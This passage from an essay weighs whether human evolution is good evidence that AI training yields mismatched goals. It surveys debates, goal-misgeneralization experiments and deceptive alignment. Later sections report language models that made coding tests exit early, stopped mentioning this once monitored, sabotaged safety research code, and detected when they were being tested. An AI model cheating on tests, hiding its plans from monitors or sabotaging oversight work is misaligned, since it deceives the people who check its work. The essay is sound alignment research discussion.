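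The funnel gives a reason to expect less mismatch in AI than in humans. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a nearly opposite conclusion in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the book's online supplement. They argue that early humans benefited from looking like good friends, but genes had too little room for a complete guide to faking friendship, so making people who really were friendly was simpler. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns in a model, so the model can produce friendly text without being friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk.

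Another page of the supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, gives a similar account of empathy. Our ancestors could predict one another by using their own brains as a template, which is probably why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. An AI that learns to model humans can't use this shortcut because it doesn't start with a humanlike brain. Yudkowsky and Soares present this story as a guess. It is about how humans came to be kind, whereas the argument from contraception is about why they don't pursue fitness.

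A wide channel removes one cause of mismatch but leaves another. In the earlier example with two inputs, gradient descent could adjust both weights, but every perfect solution had the same loss. Similarly, if two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, direct access to the weights doesn't help, because the loss is the same for both goals.

### Selection or reward

Pope objects that the human case rests on the wrong comparison. People learn throughout their lives from reward signals and from errors in their predictions. Modern humans are therefore fresh copies of the system, trained in the modern environment from birth, rather than a system that was trained on the savannah and was then put in a new one. A child who loves ice cream has eaten some and found it rewarding, so the liking results from training, not from a failure to generalize from it.

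In his work on brain-like AI, Steven Byrnes draws a similar parallel, in which the genome corresponds to the code programmers write, including the reward function, and a lifetime of learning corresponds to training.

| | Natural selection | Learning within a life | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it adjusts | Genes | Connections in one brain | Weights in one network |
| How often | Once a generation | Continually | At every training step |
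| What it favours | Genes that spread | Rewarding actions and accurate predictions | Low loss or high reward |

Learning within a human life resembles AI training much more closely than evolution does. Pope therefore considers it far more informative about AI, but adds that this is a very low bar.

The better comparison also shows a mismatch, but a milder one. Many people refuse to try heroin, although they expect it to be intensely rewarding, because they care about their work or their families. Parents buy life insurance to protect their children, although they will never see the children's relief. Rewards helped form these goals, but the goals are not to get as much reward as possible. They concern things the person found rewarding or learned to value, so they are easier to predict than a taste for ice cream would have been from observing our ancestors on the savannah.

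Pope's objection also doesn't cover every case. An adult who already likes sweet drinks may choose one with sucralose the first time it is on sale. They have never tasted sucralose, so they are applying an old preference in a new situation.

### Are humans a failure by the standard of fitness?

Jacob Cannell (2023) argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are a spectacular success at reproduction. If a typical species of great ape scores 1, Cannell gives humans more than 10,000. This fits the population figures of about 8 billion people and perhaps 300,000 chimpanzees. If intelligence usually led a species to abandon reproduction, Cannell would expect to find the ruins of other civilizations whose builders had died out. Cannell concedes that this evidence is biased, since we could not be here to look if our own ancestors had failed.

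One critic replied that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose a gene adds 0.1 to its carrier's average number of surviving offspring, but gradually lowers everyone's average by 0.4 as it spreads through the whole population. Organisms average 1.2 surviving offspring when none have the gene and 0.9 when all do. Carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene takes over, and the population then shrinks by a tenth every generation.

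Cannell answered that such a gene could fail in the long run by being too successful, which creates selection pressure at the level of the group or species to guard against it. The critic accepted that selection can act at those levels, but argued that selection within the species produced nearly all of humans' design. The critic also objected to choosing an extreme result afterwards and claiming that the process had been optimizing for it, which is the same mistake as giving a landslide a high score for where its rocks end up.

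The two continued their debate in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell pointed out that many individuals in most species fail to reproduce, and that some men go to great lengths to donate sperm, even committing serious crimes. The critic replied that few men are eager to donate, and that many people who could raise children avoid having them. Cannell holds that a population can be well aligned even if hardly any of its members are. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the variety of human values as a bad sign, because engineers want a process that gives the same result every time.

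The critic eventually withdrew the word "misaligned" after concluding that natural selection has no goals about the long-term future, so nobody can be misaligned with it. The critic replaced it with "selection-misalignment", which keeps the part that matters for AI, that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce an agent that plans to achieve another. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) also rejects fitness as the target, but suggests that evolution is evidence for robust alignment.

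Cannell and the critic are mostly answering different questions. Population size measures the results of human goals so far, while inner alignment concerns the goals themselves. The large population could be a by-product of farming and medicine, which people developed because they wanted food and health. Human population growth does show that an agent can pursue the wrong goal for thousands of years and still score very well on the original one.

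### What greater power adds

An agent doesn't have to be powerful for its objective to differ from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent pseudo-aligned if the two objectives agree on the training data but not everywhere else. In the maze with red doors, seeking doors and seeking red objects scored equally well in training. A crude robot that turns towards the nearest red patch could fail when the doors are blue, in the same way as a planner that maps the whole maze.

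Suppose training has a 10% chance of producing an agent that seeks red objects, and every red object it reaches outside training causes one unit of damage. A weak agent with this goal reaches three a day, and a strong one 300. The expected damage is 0.3 units a day for the weak agent and 30 for the strong one, although the chance of a mismatched goal is the same.

Stronger optimization can also widen the gap between two goals that usually agree. Suppose an agent picks the best of *n* options by its own standard, which correlates with ours at 0.8, and scores on both standards follow bell curves. On average, its choice falls short of our best option by about 0.3 standard deviations with ten options and about 0.6 with 1,024. The choice from 1,024 is still better for us on average than the choice from ten, so the extra power does no harm in this example. Soares expects much worse outcomes because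 the best options often lie at extremes, where similar standards can differ widely.

Power arguably also makes a mismatch more likely to matter, since only a capable agent can reach situations where the two goals favour different actions. An ape that loved sex and had no interest in fitness could not have invented the contraceptive pill. An AI that can only answer questions may never face a choice between helping its operators and taking over their computers. This is a good reason not to infer safety from the good behaviour of weak systems, but the mismatch existed before the agent could act on it.

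Greater ability can also change which goals survive training. A robot that turns towards red patches is too simple to understand what its developers want, but a capable model could form a clear concept of it, and training could then attach the model's goals to that concept. Human evolution offers little guidance on whether this would happen, because people learned about fitness too recently for selection to respond. But Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a model understands the base objective and pursues it during training only as a means to some other goal. Because the model would already score well, training would put no pressure on that other goal to change.

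These effects depend on what the agent understands, which situations it can reach and which of those training covered, not on whether the agent is a stronger optimizer than the process that built it. The comparison with natural selection can mislead here because humans have both unusual goals and unusual power, which makes it easy to assume that the power caused the mismatch.

Cannell's defence of the human record depends on power being spread across a large population, in which unusual individuals largely cancel out. Cannell says the analogy no longer holds if the first AI to pass some threshold suddenly takes over the world, and compares this to one medieval person conquering the world by magic. Cannell gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness, and agrees that a comparable risk from AI would be high.

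### Goal mismatch in trained systems

Langosco, Koch and colleagues reproduced something very like the red-door failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on a video game in which the reward was a coin at the far right of every level. When they then put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end, still jumping over obstacles competently. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made this much less common.

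In another of their games, agents earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so agents did better by picking up every one. When the team made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. This resembles the human taste for sugar, which was useful when sugar was hard to find.

Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found a similar failure in agents that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The agents trained alongside an expert and learned to follow it. When the team replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agents followed the partner even though they kept losing reward.

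All these agents were far weaker optimizers than people are, which confirms that a mismatch can arise without much optimization power. But the experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show that the agents searched for anything internally, and "go right" may have been a habit rather than a mesa-objective.

More recent findings concern language models that companies sell or are developing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), an OpenAI team reported that a model in training had learned to pass coding tests by making programs exit before the tests could fail. When the team penalized the model for writing about such plans, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The cheating began because the reward gave credit for it, so this is not a pure case of inner misalignment.

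Anthropic researchers came closer to a pure case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that had not been rewarded. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

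The team then repeated the training with a prompt that told the model cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Rewarding almost the same actions therefore led to very different behaviour elsewhere, depending on how the prompt described them. This is good evidence that reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns to pursue. It also suggests that developers, unlike natural selection, can influence the outcome without improving the reward.

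Experiments from 2026 fit the view that giving agents more freedom reveals problems. In the cloud scheduling task, only the agent that could choose its own methods read future information from the simulator. But it was told to lower costs and did so, which again suggests a faulty test more than a mistaken goal.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct evidence like this should replace the analogy. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, but nobody would estimate a particular war's casualties from that fact when reports from the front were available. Broad comparisons with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, when there were no capable AI systems to study.

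The human case is weak evidence about how often strong selection produces a mismatched agent, one whose goals differ from what it was selected for. Suppose the rate is 90% under one theory and 10% under another. If humans were a typical case, observing one mismatch would favour the first theory by nine to one. But if our ancestors could not represent fitness, a mismatch was almost certain under both theories, so observing it barely favours either.

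Experiments now provide better evidence than the human case that training can produce the wrong goals, and researchers can vary the conditions to find out why. The human case still provides some evidence about what happens when agents with mismatched goals become able to remake their surroundings, which no experiment has tested. But it is a single case, and Cannell and the critic interpret it in opposite ways. METR found that recent models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so current AI systems provide less direct evidence than their number suggests.
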